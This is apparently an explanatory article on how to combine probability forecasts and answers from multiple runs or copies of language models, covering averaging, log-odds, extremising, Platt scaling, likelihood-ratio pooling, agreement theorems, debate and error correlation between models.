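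The mean can still score worse than the best run. One of Murphy's questions asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. Four of five copies thought it more likely than not. The fifth had worked out that the site used static map images, which someone would have to edit by hand, and reported 28 per cent. The mean was 57 per cent, and the site did not display the name in time. The mean scored about 0.32, which is better than the average run at about 0.36 but far worse than the dissenting copy at 0.08. Before the outcome is known, an operator cannot reliably tell such a copy from one that has made a mistake.

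The gain from averaging equals the variance of the reports, so averaging doesn't help when every copy reports the same wrong probability. As with numerical estimates, ten runs give nine tenths of the expected gain.

### Where the proof fails for log-odds

The proof works because squared error is a *convex* function of the reported probability, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The value of a convex function at an average is never more than the average of its values. The Brier score is not convex as a function of log-odds. If the event does not happen, the score is p², and its graph against log-odds curves upwards when p is below two thirds and downwards when p is above that. Averaging log-odds therefore never gives a worse score than the copies' average score when every copy gives the eventual outcome at least a one-third chance, but it can when some copies are confidently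 wrong.

Suppose one copy reports 50 per cent and another reports 99 per cent. The mean of the two is 74.5 per cent, while averaging their log-odds gives 90.9 per cent.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two runs' scores | 0.125 | 0.615 |
| Mean (74.5%) | 0.065 | 0.555 |
| Mean log-odds (90.9%) | 0.008 | 0.826 |

If the event does not happen, averaging the log-odds is much worse than picking one of the runs at random. In expectation, averaging the log-odds is worse than a random pick when the event's true probability is below about 64 per cent, and better than the plain mean only when it is above about 83 per cent.

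The guarantee holds again if the operator uses the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. This penalty is convex in the log-odds, so the mean log-odds can't score worse than the runs do on average. The mean probability can't either.

In practice the two methods give similar results. Murphy tested both on 400 questions with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and averaging log-odds was slightly better, though not consistently. Averaging log-odds is also less affected when a run crashes and the software enters 50 per cent in its place. If four copies report 95 per cent and the fifth crashes, the mean falls by 9 points, but the forecast from averaging log-odds falls by only about 4, because 50 per cent is zero on the log-odds scale.

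### What repeated forecasts have gained

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which ten copies of OpenAI's o3 each search the news and report a probability. On ForecastBench, a public set of yes-or-no questions about future events, the plain mean of the ten probabilities scored 0.1140, the trimmed mean 0.1142 and the median 0.1138, compared with 0.1182 for one run picked at random. The three averages are too close together to rank.

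The ambiguity decomposition implies that the gap of 0.0042 between the single run's score and the mean's should equal the average variance of the ten reports. Its square root, about 6.5 percentage points, is a rough measure of how far a typical run differs from the mean. This estimate is noisy, since another random selection of single runs in the same study scored 0.1199, which would imply nearly 8 points. If the 0.0042 is right, averaging unlimited runs would lower the score by only another 0.0005. Alur and colleagues also drew samples from 50 runs on each of 1,610 prediction-market questions. The score fell sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, and only modestly from five to fifteen.

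Combining ten runs helped a newer model somewhat more. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026, after the model's training data ended. Combining ten runs lowered the Brier score by 6.6 per cent. It also removed some contradictions between forecasts on related questions. For instance, the chance that a candidate wins by at least 5 points should never exceed the chance of a win by at least 1 point, and violations of this kind fell by 53 per cent. The rest remained, so sampling noise was probably not the only cause.

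In these studies each copy searched for its own evidence, so the runs differed in their evidence as well as in their random numbers. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) instead gave every run of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the same news summaries for a question. They compared single runs with the median of five runs on 965 questions. They did the same with versions of the model they had trained on resolved questions, including one whose reward was its negative Brier score.

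| Forecaster | Method | Single run | Combined | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with search (Alur and colleagues) | Mean of 10 | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with search (Yuan and colleagues) | Combination of 10 | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 6.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b (Turtel and colleagues) | Median of 5 | 0.1861 | 0.1788 | 3.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b after Brier training (Turtel and colleagues) | Median of 5 | 0.1648 | 0.1610 | 2.3% |

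The scores in different rows come from different questions, so only the reductions are comparable. In the last two rows, training lowered the score of a single run by 0.0213, nearly three times the reduction from taking the median of five runs of the untrained model. Turtel and colleagues estimate that this improvement came mainly from less bias and better use of information, and hardly at all from less noise. All copies of a model share its biases and its way of using information, so more runs of the untrained model could not have produced this improvement.

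Averaging also helps less when the copies' forecasts vary less. Murphy had each copy keep a structured summary of its evidence and current probability while it searched. On questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, this cut the typical spread between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0. The gain from averaging depends on the square of the spread, so it should shrink to roughly a tenth of its former size. The combined forecasts still became more accurate because the individual runs had improved. With GPT-5.4, the same change slightly increased the spread and brought no clear improvement.

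### Two reasons for extremising

Averages of human forecasts are often too close to 50 per cent. In 2014, Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for moving them further from 50 per cent. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarises these reasons as compression of the probability scale and the pooling of partly independent information.

Averaging compresses reported probabilities towards the middle because they cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. Someone whose best estimate is 97 per cent can err upwards by at most 3 points but downwards by far more. The average of many noisy reports of that estimate will therefore be below 97 per cent.

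The argument from information assumes that forecasters know different things. Suppose several people each know a different fact that makes an event more likely. Each person reports a moderate probability, but someone who knew all the facts would be more confident than any of them. This argument doesn't apply when copies have the same evidence.

Noise remains a reason, but for copies it justifies only a small correction. Let B be the variance between runs of one question and V the variance of the model's average report across questions. If single runs are well calibrated, so that events given 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time, the covariance between a run's report and the outcome equals the variance of the reports, V + B. Averaging many runs removes the noise, which has no connection with the outcome. The covariance therefore stays at V + B while the variance falls to V. The straight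 line that best predicts outcomes from the averaged reports then has a slope of

(V + B) / V = 1 + B/V

Alur and colleagues' results imply that B is about 0.005. Suppose the model's average reports have an overall mean of 50 per cent and typically lie 30 points from it, so that V is 0.09. The slope is then about 1.06, and an average of 70 per cent should become 71 per cent. Extremising by √3 would instead raise it to 81 per cent.

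### Correcting a model that hedges

Despite this, √3 worked well in Alur and colleagues' test. Extremising the mean of ten runs by this factor lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger improvement than averaging did. Extremising the mean log-odds by the same factor gave 0.1085. The factor comes from a 2022 analysis by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, who studied experts with different but overlapping information, so their argument gives no reason to use √3 for copies that have read the same evidence.

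Alur and colleagues attribute the gain to hedging. They argue that language models tend to report probabilities too close to 50 per cent, probably because of training on human feedback. One of their examples asks whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. One copy of the model estimated the chance of a new record in any given week at about 0.13 per cent, which implies a chance of more than 99 per cent that the record would survive the month. It then allowed for the Paris Olympics and for possible changes to the Wikipedia page, and finally lowered its answer from 98 to 97 per cent to cover unknown risks. Some of this caution was sensible, since swimmers break more records at major meets. But if a model hedges like this on every question, its forecasts will be too close to 50 per cent on average, and every copy will share the error.

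The best factors for people and copies also suggest that hedging is the main reason to extremise. Alur and colleagues found that a factor of 1.72 most improved the forecasts of human superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), while 2.27 worked best for their own system. If differences in information were the main reason, we would expect people to need the larger correction. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the copies had searched separately and both factors were chosen using the same questions that were used to judge them.

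Extremising helps only if the reported probabilities are too close to 50 per cent. Moving a forecast from 70 to 81.3 per cent lowers its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.035 if the event happens, but raises it from 0.49 to 0.66 if it does not. The change improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 75.6 per cent of the time, the midpoint of the two forecasts. If they happen 70 per cent of the time, extremising worsens the expected score from 0.210 to 0.223.

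Other models do not clearly need the correction. In Yuan and colleagues' study of GPT-5.1, a correction of this type raised the Brier score by 1.7 per cent. Murphy saw small gains with Kimi K2.5 in preliminary tests but no clear overall gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' forecasts as widely overconfident, with biases that vary by subject. An overconfident model's forecasts should be moved towards 50 per cent, but the √3 correction would move them away from it.

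Disagreement between runs is not necessarily a reason to move the combined probability towards 50 per cent. Murphy tested a rule that pulled the average log-odds towards zero when the runs were widely scattered. He tested different strengths of pull on questions left out of the fitting, and the best strength was zero.

### Fitting the correction on resolved questions

An operator can measure how timid or bold a model is by running it on questions with known outcomes. The usual correction, named *Platt scaling* after John Platt, has two adjustable numbers:

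corrected log-odds = a × ℓ + b

where ℓ is the log-odds of the combined forecast. Alur and colleagues show that extremised mean log-odds is the special case with b = 0 and a = d. The fit proceeds as follows.

1. Run the model on each resolved question with the prompt and number of runs that later use will have, and combine the reports.
2. Choose the a and b that give the corrected forecasts the best average score. Ordinary logistic regression does this for the logarithmic score.
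3. Check on other resolved questions that the correction improves the forecasts, and keep the uncorrected average if it does not.

The model is underconfident if a is above 1 and overconfident if a is below 1. Suppose events with a combined forecast of 70 per cent happen 78 per cent of the time. The log-odds of these two numbers are 0.85 and 1.27, so with b at zero, a is about 1.5. With a hundred questions forecast near 70 per cent, the standard error of the 78 per cent would be about 4 points, which barely distinguishes it from 70. Fitting a and b to all the questions together makes better use of a small set.

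The shift b corrects a model that leans towards "yes" or "no". Only 28.5 per cent of the events in Turtel and colleagues' test happened, and training lowered many of the model's forecasts, which suggests that the untrained model had overestimated the chances of events. Extremising a forecast of 60 per cent for an event that has a 40 per cent chance would increase the error, whereas a negative b would reduce it.

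The resolved questions should resemble those the operator will face later. Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on ForecastBench and tested it on questions left out of the fit, which lowered the score from 0.1140 to 0.1071. Fitting it on a different set of questions lowered the score only to 0.1104, about half the improvement. The fixed factor of √3 did almost as well as the ForecastBench fit on these questions, but an operator could not have known that without testing it.

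The model must also not know how the questions turned out. Its training data may contain the answers, and so may its search results, because web pages change after publication. In Alur and colleagues' tests, a search limited to July 2024 returned a share price from July 2025. As a forecaster, gpt-oss-120b seemed to outperform every other model, but 17 per cent of its searches had returned information from the future, affecting 57 per cent of the questions. A model that has seen the answers will be right far more often than its cautious probabilities suggest, so an operator who fits the correction on such questions may choose too large a value of a.

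### Asking another copy to combine the forecasts

An operator can combine the forecasts by using another copy of the model as a supervisor, which reads the other copies' forecasts and reasoning, instead of using a formula. Alur and colleagues compared three kinds of supervisor, each working from ten forecasts per question.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run at random | 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
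| Supervisor writes its own forecast without searching | 0.1168 |
| Plain mean | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The supervisor that picked one forecast did barely better than a random choice. Picking one gives up the guaranteed gain from averaging, so it helps only if the supervisor can recognise the better forecasts, and this one mostly could not. The supervisor that wrote its own forecast did somewhat better but was still less accurate than the mean. Alur and colleagues concluded from its written reasoning that such supervisors give too much weight to outlying opinions.

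The best of the three first identified where the ten copies disagreed, for example about how often similar events had happened in the past. It then searched for information on those points, produced a new forecast and rated its confidence in the change. The system used the new forecast only when that confidence was high and otherwise kept the mean, which limits the damage a poor supervisor can do.

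The advantage over the mean is small (0.0015) and may not carry over to other systems. Murphy tried a similar method in preliminary tests, giving a final model the copies' reasoning but not their probabilities. That model could also search, but it did worse than the plain mean. It is also unclear how much the supervisor adds once the forecasts are extremised. Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 both for the mean with the √3 correction and for their complete system, including the supervisor.

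A supervisor may do better with training. Yuan and colleagues generated questions logically related to each original one, such as its opposite, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to read each group's forecasts and reasoning and correct the forecasts together. This lowered the Brier score by 9.3 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for combining ten runs of the original question. When they gave the smaller model only the probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7 per cent. The reasoning includes what each copy found in its searches, which is missing from the probabilities.

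## What if the copies have seen different evidence?

Averaging is suitable when the copies have read the same evidence. If each copy has read a different document, an average loses part of what they found. Several documents that each make an event somewhat more likely can together make it very likely, but an average is never higher than the highest probability a copy reported.

Copies with the same weights and prompt start from the same prior and handle evidence the same way, so differences between their reports mainly reflect differences in evidence. This is an advantage over a panel of strangers, who may disagree because they began with different assumptions or reason differently.

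### Combining likelihood ratios

Let H be the claim that the bridge will open this year, and suppose three copies have each read one document: E₁, E₂ and E₃. By Bayes' rule, the odds of H after all three documents are

[P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | H) / P(E₁, E₂, E₃ | not H)]

If the documents are independent given the outcome, each joint probability is the product of three separate ones, and the right-hand bracket splits into three likelihood ratios:

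posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

"Independent given the outcome" means that someone who already knew whether the bridge would open could not use one document to predict what another contains. The documents may still tend to agree, since they are all about the same bridge.

The operator can apply this rule without seeing the documents. A copy that has read only E₁ should report odds equal to the prior odds times LR₁, so the operator can divide the reported odds by the prior odds to get LR₁. A prior of 20 per cent gives prior odds of 0.25.

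| Copy's report | Reported odds | Likelihood ratio of its document |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.71 |

The three ratios multiply to 18.3, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 4.57, or a probability of 82 per cent. The mean of the reports is 40 per cent. This is too low because each copy raised its estimate from 20 per cent on different evidence, and averaging does not combine that evidence. A fourth copy that found nothing relevant would report 20 per cent, which would leave the combined probability at 82 per cent but lower the mean to 35.

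### Counting one document twice

This is the product rule, which fails badly when copies share evidence. Suppose the prior probability is 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25. Two copies read the same document and both report 40 per cent, while a third reads a different document and reports 30 per cent. Counting the shared document once gives odds of 0.25 × 2.67 × 1.71 = 1.14, or 53 per cent. The product rule counts it twice, multiplying by 2.67 again, and gives 75 per cent.

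You can't tell from the reports alone which calculation is right. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, illustrate this with a coin picked at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the coin come up heads, and both report a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3, but if they saw different flips, it is 4/5.

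Pages at different web addresses may contain the same evidence, as when ten news sites reprint one press release. Goldman's formula for a second expert also applies to a second document. Once you have counted the press release, each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it adds no evidence.

### Partial overlap

In most cases, the copies' evidence partly overlaps. In Satopää and colleagues' model, the evidence is a pool of many small items that count for or against an event, and the event happens if they sum to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some part of the pool and reports the event's probability given that sum. In the simplest version, every forecaster sees a share δ of the pool, and any two have a proportion λ of their evidence in common.

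The best combined forecast first averages the reports on the probit scale, which expresses a probability as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (0.52 for 70 per cent). It then multiplies that average by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The formula for γ is the same as the one for the effective number of runs, except that overlap replaces error correlation. The table shows the result for five copies that each see a tenth of the evidence and whose reports, averaged on the probit scale, come to 70 per cent.

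| Overlap λ | Multiplier | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 82% |
| 0 | 6.71 | 99.98% |

Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 world events, using forecasts from 44 people with exceptional records. They estimated δ and λ separately for each event from the forecasts alone, treating similar forecasts as a sign of overlapping evidence. Their method had a better Brier score than three kinds of plain average. An operator of copies can measure overlap more directly by logging which pages each copy opened.

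Copies that search separately probably find much of the same evidence, because they tend to think of similar queries. In Murphy's WorldAtlas example, all five copies' probabilities fell after the first search or two, and the copies followed different leads only after that. The results of Alur and colleagues also suggest overlap. If their ten copies had found independent evidence and the prior was 50 per cent, the right correction would have been to multiply the average log-odds by ten. The best factor was 2.27, and part of that probably corrected for hedging.

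### Separating shared from private information

Averages of numerical estimates also give shared information too much weight. Suppose many copies estimate the cost of the bridge. They have all read the same briefing, which points to $60 million. Each has also read a different private document, and the figures in these documents scatter around the true cost of $100 million. If every copy gives the briefing and its own document equal weight, the estimates average about $80 million. Adding copies does not move the average toward $100 million, because every estimate includes the briefing's error.

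*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes asking each judge a second question: what will the others estimate, on average? A copy with an estimate of f should expect the other private documents to centre on f, so it predicts an average of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × f. Across all copies, these predictions average 70. The copies' own estimates are higher than that, so the private evidence must point above the briefing. If f̄ is the average estimate, ḡ the average prediction and w the weight on private evidence, the corrected estimate is

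f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) / w = 80 + 10 / 0.5 = 100

The operator usually doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's cautious version, *minimal pivoting*, adds the gap of 10 once and gives 90. Rilling (2024) proves in *Neutral Pivoting* that, for a large crowd that fits the model, adding up to twice the gap never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average. Minimal pivoting had a smaller error than the plain average in each of twelve datasets of human judgements, but the gain varied widely. In one experiment on biased coins, it cut the typical error from 12.8 percentage points to 10.7, and adding twice the gap cut it to 9.4. On a set of basketball results, the error barely changed.

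An operator who handed out the documents can skip the second question and ask the model for a report based on the briefing alone. When the reports are probabilities, this one replaces the prior. Suppose the briefing alone leads to 40 per cent, and two copies that have each read a further document report 50 and 60 per cent. Relative to 40 per cent, the private documents have likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 2.25, which give a combined probability of 69 per cent. Using the original prior of 20 per cent would instead give ratios of 4 and 6 and a combined probability of 86 per cent, which is too high because it counts the briefing twice.

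### Letting copies exchange probabilities

Copies could also tell each other their probabilities and then revise them. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. Common knowledge means that both know the probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

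The proof starts with the set of all situations that common knowledge leaves open. One person's information divides these situations into groups, and that person must report the same probability, q₁, in every group, because otherwise the report would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the whole set is a weighted average of its probabilities in the groups, so it is also q₁. By the same argument for the other person, it is q₂, so q₁ and q₂ are equal.

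Two copies can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, there are four equally likely situations, and a claim is true in situations 1 and 4. Copy A learns whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. Copy B learns only whether it is situation 4. The actual situation is 1, so A reports 1/2 and B reports 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's number in advance, so hearing it gives neither a reason to change its own.

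Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that the disagreement ends if the two keep announcing their probabilities and updating on what they hear, provided each has only finitely many possible pieces of information. In the example, this takes three announcements.

1. A announces 1/2. B learns nothing, because A would have said this in any of the four situations.
2. B announces 1/3, which rules out situation 4 publicly. If the situation were 3, A would now know that the claim is false.
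3. A announces 1/2 again, which rules out situation 3. B is left with situations 1 and 2 and moves to 1/2.

Agreement can take many rounds. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct cases in which both sides repeat the same conflicting numbers for any chosen number of rounds before suddenly agreeing. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they prove that any finite sequence of announcements could come from two perfectly rational speakers, as long as neither speaker disagrees after the other has claimed certainty. An operator therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether copies are updating sensibly.

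The final agreement may also miss what the combined evidence would show. In an example from an online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, two people each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that they rolled the same number. Each says 1/6 whatever the roll, so they agree immediately and learn nothing, although sharing their rolls would settle the question. *We Can't Disagree Forever* proves that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, each roll leads to a slightly different probability, such as 16.6 or 17.0 per cent, so stating the probability reveals the roll. But both of these round to 17, so copies that report whole percentages would not reveal which of the two numbers was rolled.

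In the review's second example, a coin lands heads either 90 or 10 per cent of the time, with equal prior probability. Two people each see one of two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads and report a 90 per cent chance that the coin favours heads. Compromise would leave them both at 90 per cent, but each should move to 94 because the other may have seen a different flip. If they learned which flips they had seen, the answer would be 90 per cent for the same flip and 99 for different ones. A copy can move towards the other copies' numbers without making this kind of inference, so the convergence that Fortuna and Bertalanič saw in debates doesn't show that copies have inferred each other's evidence.

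Aumann mentions John Harsanyi's view that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. People who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but Aumann replies that this is not conclusive evidence against Harsanyi's view, because they may still suspect each other of systematic bias. Copies come closer than people do to having a common prior, but *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that the theorem's proof also assumes common knowledge that both parties update by the rules of probability. Linardi (2017), in *Accounting for noise in the microfoundations of information aggregation*, finds that when the calculations are noisy, the exchange sometimes ends no closer to the full-information answer than the prior was.

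### Whether models' reports reveal their evidence

Likelihood ratios can be recovered from the copies' reports only if the copies update correctly, and language models often do not. Zhu and Griffiths tested four models, whose answers broke the rules of probability in a way that suggests every report is pulled towards 50 per cent. Larger models were more coherent, but none was fully coherent. All four models are now old, so the size of the error may be different in current ones.

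Even a small pull towards 50 per cent can badly distort a product of likelihood ratios. In the formula from Zhu and Griffiths, with n = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 20 per cent is reported as 25 per cent. Suppose ten copies each read an irrelevant document and report 25 per cent. An operator who uses a prior of 20 per cent will compute a likelihood ratio of 1.33 for each document. Multiplying the prior odds by all ten ratios gives a probability of 82 per cent, when it should have stayed at 20 per cent.

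The operator can avoid this mistake by asking the same model for its prior, using the same prompt without a document. The model would also report 25 per cent on average, so each irrelevant document would then have a ratio of 1. The correction is incomplete because the pull also distorts the ratios of relevant documents. Random errors remain as well, and the rule adds them up on the log-odds scale, whereas an average would reduce them.

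A copy can also change its reported probability without new evidence. In the WorldAtlas example, one copy lowered its probability from 65 to 28 per cent as it submitted its forecast, after reconsidering pages it had already read. The revision was a good one, but an operator comparing the two reports would attribute it to a new document with a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 5.

Asking a model for the likelihood ratio directly doesn't solve the problem. Murphy found that the answers were exaggerated and often counted evidence for an event against it. The typicality ratings in Murphy's formula worked better. But when the rating model saw each result without the earlier evidence, the calculation did best with each result counted at 5 per cent of its nominal strength. When the model also saw a summary of that evidence, the best figure was between 20 and 35 per cent.

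### Pooling the documents

The operator can instead collect the documents, remove duplicates and give the whole set to a fresh copy. That copy can detect when two articles rely on the same press release, and it can use documents that matter only in combination, like the two dice rolls. The operator then does not need to recover likelihood ratios from reports.

Murphy's test of the likelihood-ratio formula favours this approach. The prior alone had a Brier score of about 0.136, and the formula improved on it only about two fifths as much as the copy that read all the search results and used its own judgement. A different model supplied the formula's ratings, which may explain part of the gap. The search results came from one copy's successive searches, so the test does not directly compare pooling evidence with combining reports from separate copies.

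Passing along the copies' reasoning instead of their documents had mixed results in the studies by Murphy and by Yuan and colleagues. Reasoning includes each copy's interpretation as well as its evidence, so a persuasive mistake may spread to the final answer.

A model that reads the pooled evidence might give too much weight to a point that many of the documents repeat. People in discussion groups similarly tend to concentrate on information that they all have, as Tausczik and Boons note in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*. The pooled documents may also be too long for a model to use well. Summaries could help. In a small test by Murphy, copies that kept only their latest summary and newest search result forecast at least as well as copies that kept the full history, though the difference was within the margin of error.

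One copy's report on the pooled documents still contains sampling noise, so the operator can give the same documents to several fresh copies and average their reports. Averaging is appropriate again because these copies have all seen the same evidence.

If the documents cannot be pooled, for example because they are confidential, the operator can use a rule between the average and the full product:

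combined log-odds = ℓ₀ + α × Σ(ℓ_k − ℓ₀)

Here ℓ₀ is the log-odds the model reports without any document, and ℓ_k is the log-odds copy k reports. The formula gives the product rule when α = 1 and the mean log-odds when α = 1/N. In the example with reports of 40, 50 and 30 per cent, α = 1 gives 82 per cent, α = 0.6 gives 59 per cent and α = 1/3 gives 40 per cent. The operator can choose α by testing values on resolved questions, using the same number of copies and the same search method as in later use, since both affect how much the evidence overlaps.

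## Can the copies' errors be made less alike, and how should near-copies be weighted?

Combining runs removes only the errors that differ between them, so getting a better answer from the same number of runs requires making more of the errors differ. The mildest method is to change the temperature or prompt of some copies, and the most drastic is to replace some with models from other firms. Changes to a single model have mostly left its shared errors in place. Using other models helps more, but only if they are about as accurate as the original, and even rival firms' models make many of the same mistakes. Their answers should therefore get more weight than duplicates would, but less than independent sources would.

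### Giving each copy its own strategy

If every copy starts a problem with the same bad idea, they will all fail. An obvious remedy is to tell them to start differently. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level and a five-hour limit on one graphics processor. Eight copies of gpt-oss-120b worked on each problem at temperature 1.0, and the system's vote gave somewhat more weight to confident runs. In the original prompt, the model was told to work step by step, with planning and checking. Three other prompts each contained a different instruction: try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and recall the standard techniques.

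| Prompts for the eight copies | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 8 original | 39.3 (mean of 21 attempts) |
| 5 original, 1 of each other prompt | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each prompt | 38 |
| 8 small cases | 37 |
| 8 backwards | 39 |
| 8 classify | 36 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety means worse results, but the evidence is too weak to show that. Each mixture was tried only once, and scores with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. All three mixtures scored within one standard deviation of 39.3. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first attempt, then 38 and 34. The experiment therefore found no benefit from mixing prompts, but it could have missed a small one.

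Part of the reason is probably that the new strategies were weaker. The four prompts used alone average 37.8, and the equal mixture scored 38, so any gain from variety was too small to notice. Nitarach also argues that sampling at temperature 1.0 had already made the copies' errors independent, leaving nothing for the prompts to improve. The evidence is that the estimated error correlation within each problem was always negative. But the formula compares the runs with their own average, so it gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem on which N runs are split, however they split. It therefore can't show whether the copies tend to fail on the same problems.

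Changing the temperature did not clearly help either. Single attempts at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 scored 38, 40 and 37. In the Fermi study, too, a higher temperature made copies disagree more without making their average more accurate. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) also found no significant benefit from varying the temperature when models estimated the weights of people and objects from photographs.

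The choice of model mattered much more. With the same eight runs per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31 problems on average. Raising the number of runs to 32 lowered its score to 26, because each run then had less time. The larger model solves about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, according to the competition's hosts, so on several problems the right answer can appear but lose the vote. Choosing better among the answers it already produced could have raised its score.

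### Letting copies debate

Choi and colleagues argued in 2025 that debate does not change the expected correctness of each copy, so any improvement comes from the final vote.

A simple version of their argument treats each copy's belief as an urn of balls marked with possible answers. Suppose each of five copies starts with ten balls, six of which carry the right answer. To answer, a copy draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right 60 per cent of the time. Each copy then receives all five answers and adds a matching ball to its urn for each one. On average, three of the five new balls carry the right answer, so each urn has an expected 9 right balls out of 15, which is still 60 per cent.

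A particular debate can still change how likely the copies are to be right. If all five first answers were right, each copy's chance of being right rises to 11 in 15, and if all five were wrong, it falls to 6 in 15. Such changes cancel out on average, in this round and every later one, which makes the debate what probability theorists call a *martingale*.

A vote would be right 68.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 67.5 per cent after one round. The debate makes voting slightly less accurate because it moves all five copies in the same direction, so their second answers are no longer independent.

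The argument assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. This may be false when copies can check each other's reasoning. A copy that missed a case in a proof may recognise the omission when another copy points it out, while a mistaken objection would fail the same check. Debate would raise expected correctness in such cases and lower it on questions where the common mistake sounds more convincing than the truth. The urn model also leaves out new evidence, so it doesn't cover copies that have read different documents. The Fermi study fits the model fairly well, since debate brought the copies' estimates together and left their shared error almost unchanged.

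### How alike different models are

Training another model is a bigger change than rewording a prompt, and three studies measured how much it reduces the error correlation. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used mathematics and science questions. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* asked nine models how two sentences are related. A *family* here is a line of models from one developer, such as the different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen.

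| Whose errors | Mathematics and science | Questions about images | Pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one model | 0.68 | not measured | not measured |
| Two models of one family | 0.52 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Two models of different families | 0.47 | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.39 |

In the first column, switching to a sister model lowers the correlation by 0.16, and switching to a model from another family lowers it by only 0.05 more. On three of the five question sets behind that column, models from different families were slightly more alike than the sister models. Their lower average comes mostly from one set of 30 competition problems. At a correlation of 0.47, an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about two independent ones, compared with about one and a half for unlimited runs of a single model.

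Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Nine Judges* cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in the same year that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this continues, combining the best models from different firms will help less over time.

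In Liu's jury study, four models from four firms all gave the same answer and were marked wrong on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the six answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On one of the other questions, all four models gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, where the answer key gave the same quantity per gram. On another, all four attributed a spectral line to its best-known explanation. Independent training does not protect against such errors, because every model has learned the same convention.

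### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges* is the most detailed study of a panel drawn from several firms. Guneet Kohli of Apple had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of Llama 4, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each pair, they decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The right answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

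Each judge was wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the pairs, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The effective number of judges is therefore 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.07 to 2.31. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

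The panel agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and its answer was right on 90.9 per cent of them. On the other pairs, the majority answer was right 63.1 per cent of the time. Unanimity was therefore a useful but imperfect sign that an answer was right.

Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual error rates as the real ones but erred independently on pairs of similar difficulty. The simulated panel's majority was right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72.0 per cent for the real panel. The real panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member in any of the four tests.

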